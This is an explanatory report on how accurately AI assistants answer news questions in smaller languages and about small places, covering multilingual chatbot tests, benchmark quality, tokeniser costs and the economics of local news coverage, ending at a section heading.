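Some groups already use AI more. The University of Strathclyde's *Strathclyde academics contribute to major analysis of 2026 Scottish Parliament election* reports that 25% of people aged 25 to 34 and 16% of those aged 16 to 24 often or very often used generative AI for information about the election and campaign before the vote. The American figure for chatbots leaves out many people who encounter AI without choosing it. States United cites a Pew Research Center finding that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

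News articles rank first among sources, but a county with no newsroom may have no articles about the candidates for the county board. Residents then rely on friends, candidates' websites and social media. An assistant that gives the correct registration deadline and most of the candidates' names would improve on those sources. It would help less with a question about the board's performance, because it would have to rely on many of the same websites and posts.

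## Are answers worse in smaller languages?

AI assistants tend to do worse in languages with little digital text, such as Irish and Yoruba, but a language's number of speakers doesn't reliably predict how well assistants do in it. In the most detailed test of news questions, assistants did worst in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, but nearly as well in Turkish as in English. Most of the mistakes came from finding the wrong page or no useful page.

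### Six chatbots and the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 on stories that the BBC had just published. The stories came from six of the BBC's regional services: the English one for the United States and Canada, the French one for Africa, and those in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service instead of translating an English feed.

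Each day the researchers had an AI model write 25 questions from each service's articles, in the article's language. Each question was about a detail such as a date, place or figure, and had five possible answers. The chatbots could search the web. Each answered 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 answers.

The assistants answered 91.3% of questions correctly in English, 90.0% in Turkish, 89.9% in Russian, 89.2% in Arabic, 88.9% in French and 79.3% in Hindi. The number of speakers did not determine accuracy, since Hindi has far more speakers than Turkish but scored 10.7 percentage points lower.

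Every one of the six chatbots did worst in Hindi:

| Chatbot | English | Hindi | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 90.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 88.0% | 8.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 86.0% | 10.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 82.0% | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 75.4% | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 54.6% | 19.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the chatbot with the best overall score, had the smallest gap, but it still made about three times as many mistakes in Hindi as in English. It also wrote the questions, which may have helped it slightly.

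### Wrong pages and missing pages

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the correct source. All three models agreed on the cause of just over half of the errors, so these shares are approximate, but retrieval was clearly the main problem.

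One BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered from English-language pages that put the figure at 10% to 12%. An English page may be a tolerable replacement on a subject like shipping, which interests people in many countries, but there is less likely to be one about a district council. The Hindi failures often involved village incidents, details of local administration, or statements by people whom the English-language media rarely cover.

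When the chatbots answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any news outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi. English Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations, while *Aaj Tak*, the most-cited of those outlets, received 2.2%. The citations were spread over a great many sites, so these figures don't mean that English Wikipedia outweighed the Hindi press as a whole.

The researchers also tested GPT-5 with web search switched off. Its score fell by about 31 percentage points on the English questions but only 15 on the Hindi ones. Subtracting those drops from its scores with search gives roughly 58% in English and 60% in Hindi. So GPT-5 did no worse in Hindi than in English without search, and fell behind only when it could search. The comparison is rough, since the Hindi questions may have been easier to guess, but it fits the evidence that search was the weak step.

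The reason search works less well in Hindi is harder to establish. Events may have more coverage in English, search engines may rank English pages higher, or a model may phrase its search queries badly. Suzgun and colleagues could not examine the companies' search systems, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

### How far the Hindi result applies

Part of the gap comes from the choice of stories. The BBC's Hindi service carries more local, transport and education news than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on those subjects in every language. When the researchers compared stories on the same topic, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, so someone asking from Delhi might get better answers.

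In other respects the test was easier than real life. The BBC is a prominent site, and other outlets often report the same events, whereas a small-town weekly may be the only source for what it reports. A chatbot could also score a point by finding the fact anywhere, which is how Claude exceeded 90% overall without citing the BBC once.

Having five options to choose from also helped the chatbots. When the researchers repeated the test on one day in April, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. Adding a false detail to English questions cut four chatbots' accuracy from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. Someone who half-remembers a story they heard from neighbours could easily ask such a question.

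The study didn't include any smaller languages, which is its largest limitation on this question. Even Turkish has tens of millions of speakers and a large national press.

### Fourteen languages in one study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, covered 14 languages, including Georgian, Lithuanian and Finnish. Journalists at 22 broadcasters judged 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant problems with sourcing were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy.

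The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) states that assistants do this "regardless of language or territory". Journalists in the study found problems in every language, but more often in some than in others. Of the 23 combinations of broadcaster and language, one had significant problems in 26% of answers and another in 67%.

With only about 120 answers per combination, results would usually fall between about 36% and 54% if the true rate were 45% everywhere. The actual results varied more than that, so chance can't be the only cause, but the cause may not be language either. Journalists in one country may judge more strictly than those in another. The questions also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, so a broadcaster whose website was hard to search would have done badly in any language.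 According to the report, the study was not designed to compare languages. Its list of lowest and highest results doesn't identify the broadcasters, so we can't tell from it whether the smaller languages did worse.

The study does contain two hints of an advantage for English. Assistants linked to a source more often when they answered in English, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Georgia's public broadcaster also complained that most answers relied on English-language summaries even though its journalists had asked for Georgian sources.

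All the broadcasters asked the assistants the same 30 core questions, mostly about international news, such as American tariffs and whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. An assistant can answer such questions from English pages and translate the result. Questions about a Lithuanian town would have been a harder test of its Lithuanian sources.

The results are also getting old. Among answers the BBC itself judged, the share with significant problems had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round. The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

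### Irish and African languages

Tests outside the news show more clearly how well models handle low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing AI. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two nearly identical Irish sentences was grammatical. Three native speakers averaged 90%, and the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse. The researchers knew of no leading model whose developer explicitly claimed to support Irish.

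AI models' results vary widely across African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers 14 of them and seven kinds of task. On average, every model did better in English than in the African languages. But Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translating into African languages was much harder. An assistant may therefore understand a question in a language that it writes poorly.

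*Afri-MCQA* (2026) helps separate the effect of language from that of local knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.4 and 10.5 percentage points lower on two established tests when the questions were in African languages instead of English. On questions about local culture, its score fell by only 2.4 points, but it had less room to fall because it was just 78.7% in English. Switching to English would have done little to improve its answers about local customs. Other models' scores fell more than Gemini's on all three tests.

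### Training text, web pages and search

A model learns a language from examples, so it is likely to write worse in a language with little text, which probably explains the poor results in Irish grammar. It may also know fewer facts about the places where people speak that language, which probably explains the lower scores on African culture.

Retrieval can supply only published facts, and a language with few reporters has fewer pages to find. Translating English pages may not fill this gap, because English-language reporters may have ignored the subject. The Spanish-language television stations that seem to have raised Hispanic turnout did more than translate English stories.

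In other cases the page exists, but the search engine hasn't indexed it or ranks it too low. This was part of the trouble in Hindi, since every question came from a published article. Names are particularly difficult because people can spell a Hindi name in several ways in the Latin alphabet, and a search engine has to match them all to the same person. A company can fix a weak index without hiring a reporter or training a new model.

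A small town may have all three problems at once: the model's training data contains little about it, only one outlet covers it, and the search engine ranks a national story above the local one.

### Tests that don't work

Developers also have fewer reliable tests in small languages, so they may not notice mistakes. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models, and the cheapest way to make one for a small language is to translate an English one with software. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects benchmarks in Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers.

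Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, read samples from 12 benchmarks and marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They rated none of the 250 items from a machine-translated test of common sense as valid. In a machine-translated test of general knowledge, fewer than 10% were valid, though that sample had only 28 items. The sample from a test that people had translated and adapted had no severely flawed items.

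Hiring human translators does not guarantee a good translation, however. In a reading test whose makers said they had used only human experts, the correct answer to one question was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version used the word for the bird. The researchers suspect that the translators used software.

A good model can score badly on a bad benchmark because some of the questions make no sense. A model can also score well by handling translated English rather than the Icelandic that people write. In both cases, the score is a poor guide to whether an Icelander will get a good answer.

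### What a tokeniser adds to the cost

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Companies usually charge developers by the token, so the same text costs more in a language that needs more tokens.

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) describes the usual way to build a tokeniser. The developer starts with a large sample of text, in which each character is a token. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges it into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. In the phrase "she shakes shoes", "s" and "h" occur together three times, so the program merges them into "sh". Because the sample is usually mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens, while words in other languages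 stay split into several tokens.

Churchill and Skiena counted the tokens in about 1,000 sentences and their translations. They found that the tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o needs 1.59 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and 5.91 times as many for Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia.

The ratio depends on the company as well as the language. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, compared tokenisers of widely used models on the same news stories. The table shows how many tokens each needed for every token of English:

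| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5) | Google (Gemma 3) | Alibaba (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 |
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 |

Again, the number of speakers explains little. Basque has a tiny fraction of Hindi's speakers, but its ratio is the same as Hindi's on OpenAI's tokeniser and much lower on Alibaba's. Using the Latin alphabet helps Basque, but that is not always enough. Yoruba also uses it, with added tone marks and dots, and *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's tokeniser. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) found a ratio of 3.14 for Yoruba on a different text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Serval and Câmara both work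 for companies that develop rival technology, but most of the tokenisers are public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

Suppose an assistant answers a question by reading web pages that would come to 10,000 tokens in English. Serval gives Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro as $2 per million input tokens, so reading the pages would cost 2 cents. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 needs about 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English. If Gemini has the same ratio, the pages would cost 5 cents in Amharic, and a million such questions would cost $50,000 instead of $20,000. In the same comparison, OpenAI's tokeniser needed 7.4 times as many tokens for Amharic, which would raise the total to $148,000 at the same price per token.

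Long documents can cost disproportionately more, because Google doubles Gemini 3.1 Pro's price per token when a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. A set of budget papers that came to 100,000 tokens in English would cost 20 cents to read. The same papers in Amharic would come to 250,000 tokens and cost $1, five times as much.

People who use a chatbot for free or for a monthly fee don't see these costs. The company pays them, and so does a newsroom that builds its own chatbot on a company's model. Users may still notice that the assistant can take in less text at once. Roy and colleagues calculate that a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens can hold only as much Yoruba text as would take 54,000 tokens in English, which leaves less space for retrieved pages.

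Models may also be less accurate in languages that need more tokens. Serval cites research that found this pattern across 16 African languages, but those languages may also have less training text, which could explain the lower accuracy instead. Token counts probably do not explain the poor results in Hindi. Google's Gemma 3 needs fewer tokens for Hindi than for Arabic, yet both of Google's chatbots did better in Arabic in the BBC test, although Google may have used a different tokeniser for them.

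### Are newer models closing the gap?

The gap is narrowing, at different speeds for different languages and tasks. Hindi needed 4.83 times as many tokens as English on the tokeniser OpenAI used for GPT-4, and the tokeniser that replaced it cut that ratio to a third. Amharic gained much less from the change and still needs about six or seven times as many tokens as English. But Gemma 4's ratio for Amharic is 2.5, which suggests that the higher ratio comes from the tokeniser's design rather than the language itself.

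Understanding has improved too. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on electrical and computer engineering questions in Persian and English, and found no detectable difference in overall accuracy between the two languages. Earlier models had done worse in Persian. The models still answered up to a fifth of the questions correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other. Engineering is also a favourable subject, because the formulas and much of the vocabulary are the same in both languages.

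Progress in translation can be uneven. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) tested models on scientific texts in six African languages. In the same setting, the average score rose from 49.6 for Gemini 1.5 to 55.6 for the much newer Gemini 3.1. The score for translation from Yoruba into English rose from 46.0 to 55.7, but the score from English into Yoruba rose only from 18.9 to 20.0. An assistant that improved in this way would get better at reading a Yoruba newspaper but not much better at explaining it in Yoruba.

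Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so the gaps may be smaller now. Better models should help most with grammar and translation, where the errors come from the model itself. They will help less where search results leave out the local newspaper, and hardly at all where no local newspaper exists.

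## Why would companies under-serve small places and small languages?

A company can lose money in a small market even when most people there want its product, because the fixed cost of providing it is spread over fewer customers. AI reduces this problem for small languages, since one model can work in many languages. It helps small towns much less, because somebody still has to pay a reporter to cover them.

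### How many people a service needs

Suppose a service costs F dollars a year to run in a place, however many people use it. The place has n residents, and a share s of them use the service. Each user brings in r dollars a year, from a subscription or from advertising, and costs c dollars a year to serve. The service pays for itself if

n × s × (r − c) ≥ F

In an invented example, a local news service costs $80,000 a year, enough for one reporter and some expenses. One resident in five uses it, and each user brings in $40 a year more than they cost. That comes to $8 per resident, so the service needs 10,000 residents to break even.

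In a town of 4,000, the same service would bring in $32,000 a year and lose $48,000, or $12 per resident. No company would run it there for profit, but a council or charity might cover the loss. That would be worthwhile if the external benefits, such as cleaner or cheaper local government, were worth more than $12 per resident a year. A reporter who saved the town $200,000 on one contract every four years would be worth $12.50 per resident a year. If users value the service at more than they pay, a smaller external benefit would be enough.

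Companies also decide how good to make a service. *Product Quality and Market Size*, by Berry and Waldfogel, explains that when quality is a fixed cost, a firm may invest more in it as its market grows. US newspapers in the late 1990s are an example. Fargo, North Dakota, had about 150,000 people in its metropolitan area and one daily, with 28 pages and 20 reporters and editors. Chicago had 8 million people, enough for 53 papers like Fargo's, but it had the equivalent of about five, which averaged 50 pages and 150 reporters and editors. Most American dailies cost 50 cents wherever they were, so people in large cities got more for their money.

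An AI assistant is already available in most small towns, so under-serving a town means giving its residents worse answers. A company deciding whether to improve those answers should count only the extra revenue that the improvement would bring. Many residents already use the assistant for recipes and homework, and will keep doing so even if it can't answer questions about the local council. If better local answers attract or keep only one resident in 100, instead of one in five, the break-even population rises from 10,000 to 200,000.

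### Radio stations and preference minorities

People in a large city can also miss out if they want something different from most of their neighbours, because there may be too few of them to support a product of their own. Economists call such a group a preference minority.

*Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) illustrates the problem with fruit. A seller needs ten customers to stay open. Five people in a town eat only apples, and another five prefer bananas but will buy apples if they have to, so an apple seller can serve all ten. Then five people who eat only bananas move to the town. A banana seller opens and attracts ten customers. The apple seller is left with five and closes, and the people who eat only apples get nothing. If a seller needed only one customer, both could stay open.

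Waldfogel looked for this effect in 246 US radio markets in 1997. A radio station costs the same to run however many people listen, and Black and white Americans mostly listened to different stations. Two formats accounted for just over half of Black listening but less than 2.5% of everyone else's. For every additional million Black residents, a market had about seven more stations aimed at Black listeners. An additional million white residents did not increase that number, and may have reduced it slightly. The number of Spanish-language stations likewise rose with a market's Hispanic population but not with the rest of its population.

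These comparisons are between cities in one year, so other differences between the cities may explain some of the pattern. But the pattern is what one would expect if a large population helps people mainly when it shares their tastes.

Black residents listened to the radio almost as much in markets with no Black-targeted station (17.3% were listening at any given time) as in markets with four or more (18.3%). Where they had no such station, they listened to one aimed at white people. Heavy use of an AI assistant in a small language could similarly mean that people have nothing better, so a company shouldn't take it as proof that the answers are good.

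Anderson and Waldfogel (2015) point out in *Preference Externalities in Media Markets* that daily newspaper markets tend to support a single paper, which has to decide whom to please. According to George and Waldfogel, local papers seem to have changed to suit their remaining readers when the *New York Times* entered their markets, and the make-up of the population can have a similar effect. Across 269 US metropolitan areas in the late 1990s, Black residents bought more papers where the Black population was larger and fewer where the white population was larger. White residents also bought more where the white population was larger, but the size of the Black population made no clear difference to them. The mix of subjects that papers assigned to reporters also varied with the local population, which suggests that editors were catering to the larger group.

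### When fewer products mean unequal treatment

Even someone who cared equally about every listener would set up fewer stations for a smaller group, because each would reach fewer people. A minority with fewer stations therefore isn't necessarily under-served. To account for this, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) examine how many new listeners one more station would bring in, in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*.

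In their example, a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500 listen only to stations aimed at their own group. A group's first station attracts a quarter of its members, the second attracts another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Stations aimed at the same group share its listeners equally. Each station costs $100 to run and earns $1 per listener, so it needs 100 listeners to break even.

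| Stations for the group | Majority listeners | Per station | Minority listeners | Per station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 375 | 188 | 188 | 94 |
| 3 | 438 | 146 | 219 | 73 |
| 4 | 469 | 117 | 234 | 59 |
| 5 | 484 | 97 | 242 | 48 |

The majority ends up with four stations and the minority with one. The majority's fourth station adds only 31 listeners and takes the rest of its audience from the other three. A second minority station would add about 62 listeners for the same $100, but it would go out of business. Someone would choose this arrangement only if they valued a majority listener at least twice as much as a minority listener.

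Berry and colleagues applied this reasoning to 127 US radio markets in 2005. The number of stations of each kind made sense only if a white listener counted for two to three times as much as a Black one. In 83 markets with enough data on Hispanic listeners, a non-Hispanic listener counted for 1.5 to 2 times as much as a Hispanic one. The gap was smaller partly because Hispanic people listened more to stations aimed at other audiences. These ratios are rough because they depend on a statistical model of how people would respond to stations that don't exist.

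Station owners can under-serve small audiences without being prejudiced, simply because each pursues revenue, even if most of it is taken from a rival. AI companies could do something similar by spending heavily to win American users from one another while neglecting a language in which the same money would help more people.

### How thin coverage can cost a group public money

People who get less news may also get less from the government. *Mass Media Competition, Political Competition, and Public Policy* (Strömberg, 2004) models how this could happen. An earlier version of the model, in *The Politics of Public Spending* (Strömberg, 1999), sets out the steps in detail.

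Two newspapers decide how much space to give each public service, such as day care or health care for older people. More space means that more of the people who use the service notice the news, although each extra column adds fewer readers than the one before. The papers adjust their coverage until one more column would earn the same on every subject. In symbols, this product is equal for all groups:

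n × p × v × ρ′(q)

Here n is the number of people in the group, p is what each reader is worth to the paper (including advertising), and v is how useful the news is to each of them. ρ′(q) is how much the share of the group who notice the news rises when its space, q, grows slightly. Groups therefore get more coverage if they are large, valuable to advertisers or in particular need of the news.

Two political parties then promise to spend money on these services. A promise wins votes only from people who hear about it, so the parties promise more per person to groups that are better informed. Without the newspapers, a group's size would make no difference to spending per person, because promising $10 each to twice as many people can win twice as many votes but also costs twice as much. But a news story costs the same to write however many people read it, so newspapers have a reason to favour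 large groups.

Suppose a town has 8,000 parents, each worth $50 a year to the newspapers, and 2,000 pensioners, each worth $25. The parents are worth $400,000 in total and the pensioners $50,000. Both groups find news about their own services equally useful. If every doubling of space reaches another 10% of a group, the papers will give day care eight times as much space as services for pensioners. Eight times the space is three doublings, so if 30% of pensioners hear what the parties promise on their services, 60% of parents hear what they promise on day care.

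In the simplest version of Strömberg's model, spending per person in a group is proportional to the share of the group who hear about the promised spending. Out of a budget of $900,000, each parent would get $100 and each pensioner $50. If everyone heard about the promises, each person would get $90.

Strömberg gives two examples of how advertisers' preferences can affect newspapers. In 1991, 50 local Swedish newspapers ran 878 stories about day care and 396 about health care for older people, although the two services had roughly as many users and cost about the same. Advertisers often prefer younger readers because their buying habits are less fixed. In the late 1960s, the London *Times* raised its circulation from 270,000 to 450,000, but the new readers made it no more attractive to advertisers. Its profits improved after it let circulation fall back to 300,000. Prat and Strömberg reach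 a similar conclusion in *Commercial Television and Voter Information*, where they model a commercial channel that gives more coverage to voters whom advertisers value.

These examples show that the incentives exist, but not that they change public spending. The finding that areas with less coverage of their representative in Congress received less federal money is better evidence. Strömberg's model also simplifies politics a great deal by assuming, for instance, that every voter uses exactly one public service and that parties always keep their promises.

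Like newspapers, AI companies have reasons to favour large or profitable groups. They don't have to ration space, but they have limited money and staff for improving answers. If their assistants inform the favoured groups better, politicians may have more reason to please those groups.

### The model, the language and the reporter

To answer a question about a town in its own language, a company has to pay the fixed costs of building a model, adapting it to the language, and getting somebody to report from the town. The cost of the model is spread over all the assistant's users, but the cost of adapting it is spread over only the speakers of that language. Adapting it includes collecting text, paying people to write tests and improving search. The cost of reporting is spread over only the people of the town.

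The figures in this table are invented. They assume that one person in five uses the assistant in each place or language.

| What the company pays for | Yearly cost | Users | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared model | $5 billion | 1 billion | $5 |
| Adapting it to a language with 50 million speakers | $2 million | 10 million | $0.20 |
| Adapting it to a language with 200,000 speakers | $2 million | 40,000 | $50 |
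| Reporting on a city of 200,000 people | $80,000 | 40,000 | $2 |
| Reporting on a town of 4,000 people | $80,000 | 800 | $100 |

Small groups benefit most from sharing the model. A $5 billion model built only for the 40,000 users of the smaller language would cost $125,000 per user. Instead they can use one that the company built mainly for other people. Waldfogel expected satellite and internet radio to help in a similar way, because people with unusual tastes could join listeners in other cities.

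Adapting a model to a small language is still expensive, but the cost can fall. A better tokeniser, for example, may help dozens of languages at once. Gaps between languages have already narrowed in several tests.

Gaining users elsewhere does not reduce the cost of reporting on a town. If the assistant's worldwide audience doubled, the model's cost per user would halve, but the town would still have 800 users and the same council meetings to cover. This is why small languages have better prospects than small towns. A language spoken only in a few small towns has both problems.

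### Why each company would rather let another pay

Even where reporting would earn AI companies more than it costs, each has a reason to free ride, benefiting from the reporting while leaving others to pay for it.

Suppose five companies each run an assistant that answers questions about a town, and good local reporting would bring each company an extra $30,000 a year. Together they would gain $150,000 from reporting that costs $80,000. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $50,000. If all five shared the cost, each would pay $16,000 and be $14,000 better off. If one refused and the other four paid $20,000 each, the one that refused would be $30,000 better off. Each company has the same reason to refuse, so the town may get no reporter.

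The problem can persist even where the reporting is worth much more. If each company stood to gain $100,000, any of them could hire the reporter and still make $20,000. But it would make the full $100,000 if a rival hired the reporter first, so each has a reason to wait.

Companies can free ride because any assistant can retrieve a story that is open on the web. A company could try to keep its reporting for its own users, but copyright protects a reporter's wording, not the facts. Once someone repeats that the council turned down a higher offer, rival assistants can pass it on. Keeping the story exclusive would also reduce its value to the town, because fewer voters would hear it and officials would have less to fear.

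When one AI company funds local reporting, its competitors can often use that reporting too. A newspaper that hires a reporter has the same problem, although some AI companies do pay publishers. A company can more easily keep search improvements to itself, so Google gains more from improving its own search in Hindi than from funding a Hindi newspaper that ChatGPT can also read. Competition may therefore improve the delivery of news more than it increases original reporting.

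External benefits already cause a shortage of news, and free riding makes it worse. Strömberg argues in *Media Coverage and Political Accountability* that regulation and public broadcasting can help correct this shortage.

### What users are worth to AI companies

Most of ChatGPT's users don't need to pay for it. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business customers and developers, and it began running advertisements in February 2026. The advertising helps keep ChatGPT free for more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

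By the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. This was about 2.5% of OpenAI's total revenue at the time, as 정 (2026) calculates in *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파*. By early December the rate was $3 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). But that was just after the Cyber Monday sales, and the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season. With 1.2 billion weekly users, even $3 billion is only about $2.50 per user a year.

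Advertising makes it easier to serve people who can't afford a subscription. By October ChatGPT was running ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. But advertisers usually pay more to reach people with more money to spend, so revenue per user is likely to be lower in poorer places.

OpenAI can earn advertising money from a question about finding a plumber, but may earn none from a question about how the local council voted. Gupta (2026) reports in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that OpenAI doesn't place advertisements beside sensitive topics, including politics. This rule is sensible, since people might otherwise suspect that advertisers had influenced the answer. But where it applies, OpenAI benefits from a good answer about the council only if the answer helps to keep the user or sell a subscription.

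India shows how a very large market can still bring in little per person. It has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but OpenAI finds it hard to turn them into paying subscribers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). OpenAI's Go plan costs 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and many Indians have just had it free for a year. The first of those free years ended in November, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some users who try to cancel and name Gemini as their alternative are offered three months at 99 rupees a month.

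Low revenue is a greater obstacle in languages that cost more to process. Suppose a user brings in $12 a year and asks 240 questions that require the assistant to read web pages. At the prices in the earlier comparison, reading the pages for one question costs 2 cents in English and 5 cents in Amharic. The English speaker's questions cost $4.80 a year, leaving $7.20 towards fixed costs. The Amharic speaker's cost $12, leaving nothing, so even 50 million users would not be enough to break even. Those are the prices developers pay, and Google's own costs are probably lower. But the example shows why revenue per user can matter more than the number of speakers.

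Companies that sell mainly to businesses have even less reason to improve local news. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* includes a forecast that only 5.4% of US internet users will use Anthropic's Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that subscriptions made up less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that about a third of its revenue came from outside the United States. A business that uses Claude to write software is unlikely to switch to another assistant because Claude can't find a small town's meeting minutes.

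### Why companies might do it anyway

A company may accept losses on a language now if it expects the speakers to become richer or more willing to pay. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's business in India, says that its real focus is on Hindi and regional languages, because English is not the main language in most of the country. According to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), Singh also mentioned voice features and products for cheap Android phones. All of these could help people whom ChatGPT now serves badly.

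Expected growth gives companies a good reason to invest in Hindi, but little reason to invest in a rural American county that is losing people. It may not help the smallest languages either, because even rapid growth in their use would add few customers.

Competition gives companies another reason to improve their assistants in languages other than English. Google and Perplexity have also offered Indians free subscriptions, through the telephone companies Jio and Airtel. If two assistants are equally good in English, Tamil speakers who use both languages may choose the one that is better in Tamil.

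But competing companies may all try to attract the same people. In Strömberg's model, two rival newspapers concentrate on people who are sure to buy one paper or the other. A newspaper without a rival already has those readers, so it tries harder to attract nonreaders, who are poorer on average. Strömberg also cites a 1955 study in which 80% of local political news appeared in both competing dailies. AI companies in India are still competing for many new users, so they may have more reason to reach beyond their existing audience than those newspapers did.

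Companies may also support a small language for prestige or to please a government. The $2 million in the table is only 0.005% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was $40 billion in August. Hiring one reporter at $80,000 for each of the 238 US news deserts would cost about $19 million a year, or 0.05% of that revenue. One reporter could not replace a newsroom, but the main obstacle is the low return on the spending, not a lack of money.

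Some companies have duties besides making a profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Being a public benefit corporation gives Anthropic more freedom to spend money on a small language but does not oblige it to.

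### Do people want local news?

If few people want local news, better technology and cheaper reporting will have only a limited effect. *Local elections do not increase local news demand* looked at 506 mayoral elections, when you would expect people to be most interested in local news. Google searches for "mayor" did rise, by 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100, between the month before an election and the month of the election. Local television news also mentioned the mayor more than twice as often as usual.

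But this attention brought no lasting traffic to newspaper websites and no lasting audience to the 633 television stations in the study. Close races made little difference. Many people may have wanted one fact, such as a candidate's name, and had no interest in following the news every week. An AI assistant can supply that fact well, but people who want only an occasional answer are unlikely to pay for a newsroom.

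Bang, Lheude and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Access and Exposure to Local News Media in the Digital Era*. They surveyed adults in large US media markets and modeled how people divide their time between news sources. They estimate that losing the local newspaper leaves the average resident $923 worse off, well above the cost of a year's subscription in most places. The figure for local television is $1,064.

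These estimates are surprisingly high. If most people valued a paper that much, publishers should have been able to raise prices a lot without losing many readers. The results also come from large markets, not small towns. The differences between groups may be more informative. Bang and colleagues found that minority and less-skilled residents tended to prefer local news more strongly, perhaps because changes in the local economy affect them more. Advertisers often pay less to reach low-income people, so some of those who want local news most may bring in the least revenue.

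When costs are fixed, a drop in demand can end service in small places while larger ones keep theirs. Suppose people everywhere lose some interest in local news, and the yearly margin per user in the first example falls from $40 to $20. The break-even population then doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. A town of 15,000 loses its news service while a city of 200,000 keeps one, even though interest fell equally in both. Something similar happened when Craigslist took newspapers' classified advertising, except that advertisers left as well as readers.

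What a subsidy can achieve also depends on how much people want local news. In a town of 4,000 where residents want it but are too few to support it, $12 per resident would pay for a service they would use. If they don't want it, the same money would pay for stories that few people read. The town could still benefit if officials behaved better with a reporter in the room, but a mayor may worry less about a story that few voters will see.

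## Will AI leave more or less local reporting to draw on?

AI will probably leave less local reporting to draw on, unless newsrooms spend the money it saves them on hiring or keeping reporters. AI summaries reduce clicks to other websites, so newspapers lose readers and some revenue. AI also makes parts of a reporter's job much cheaper, but so far this has clearly led only to more articles, and not clearly to more original reporting.

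### Falling traffic to newspapers' websites

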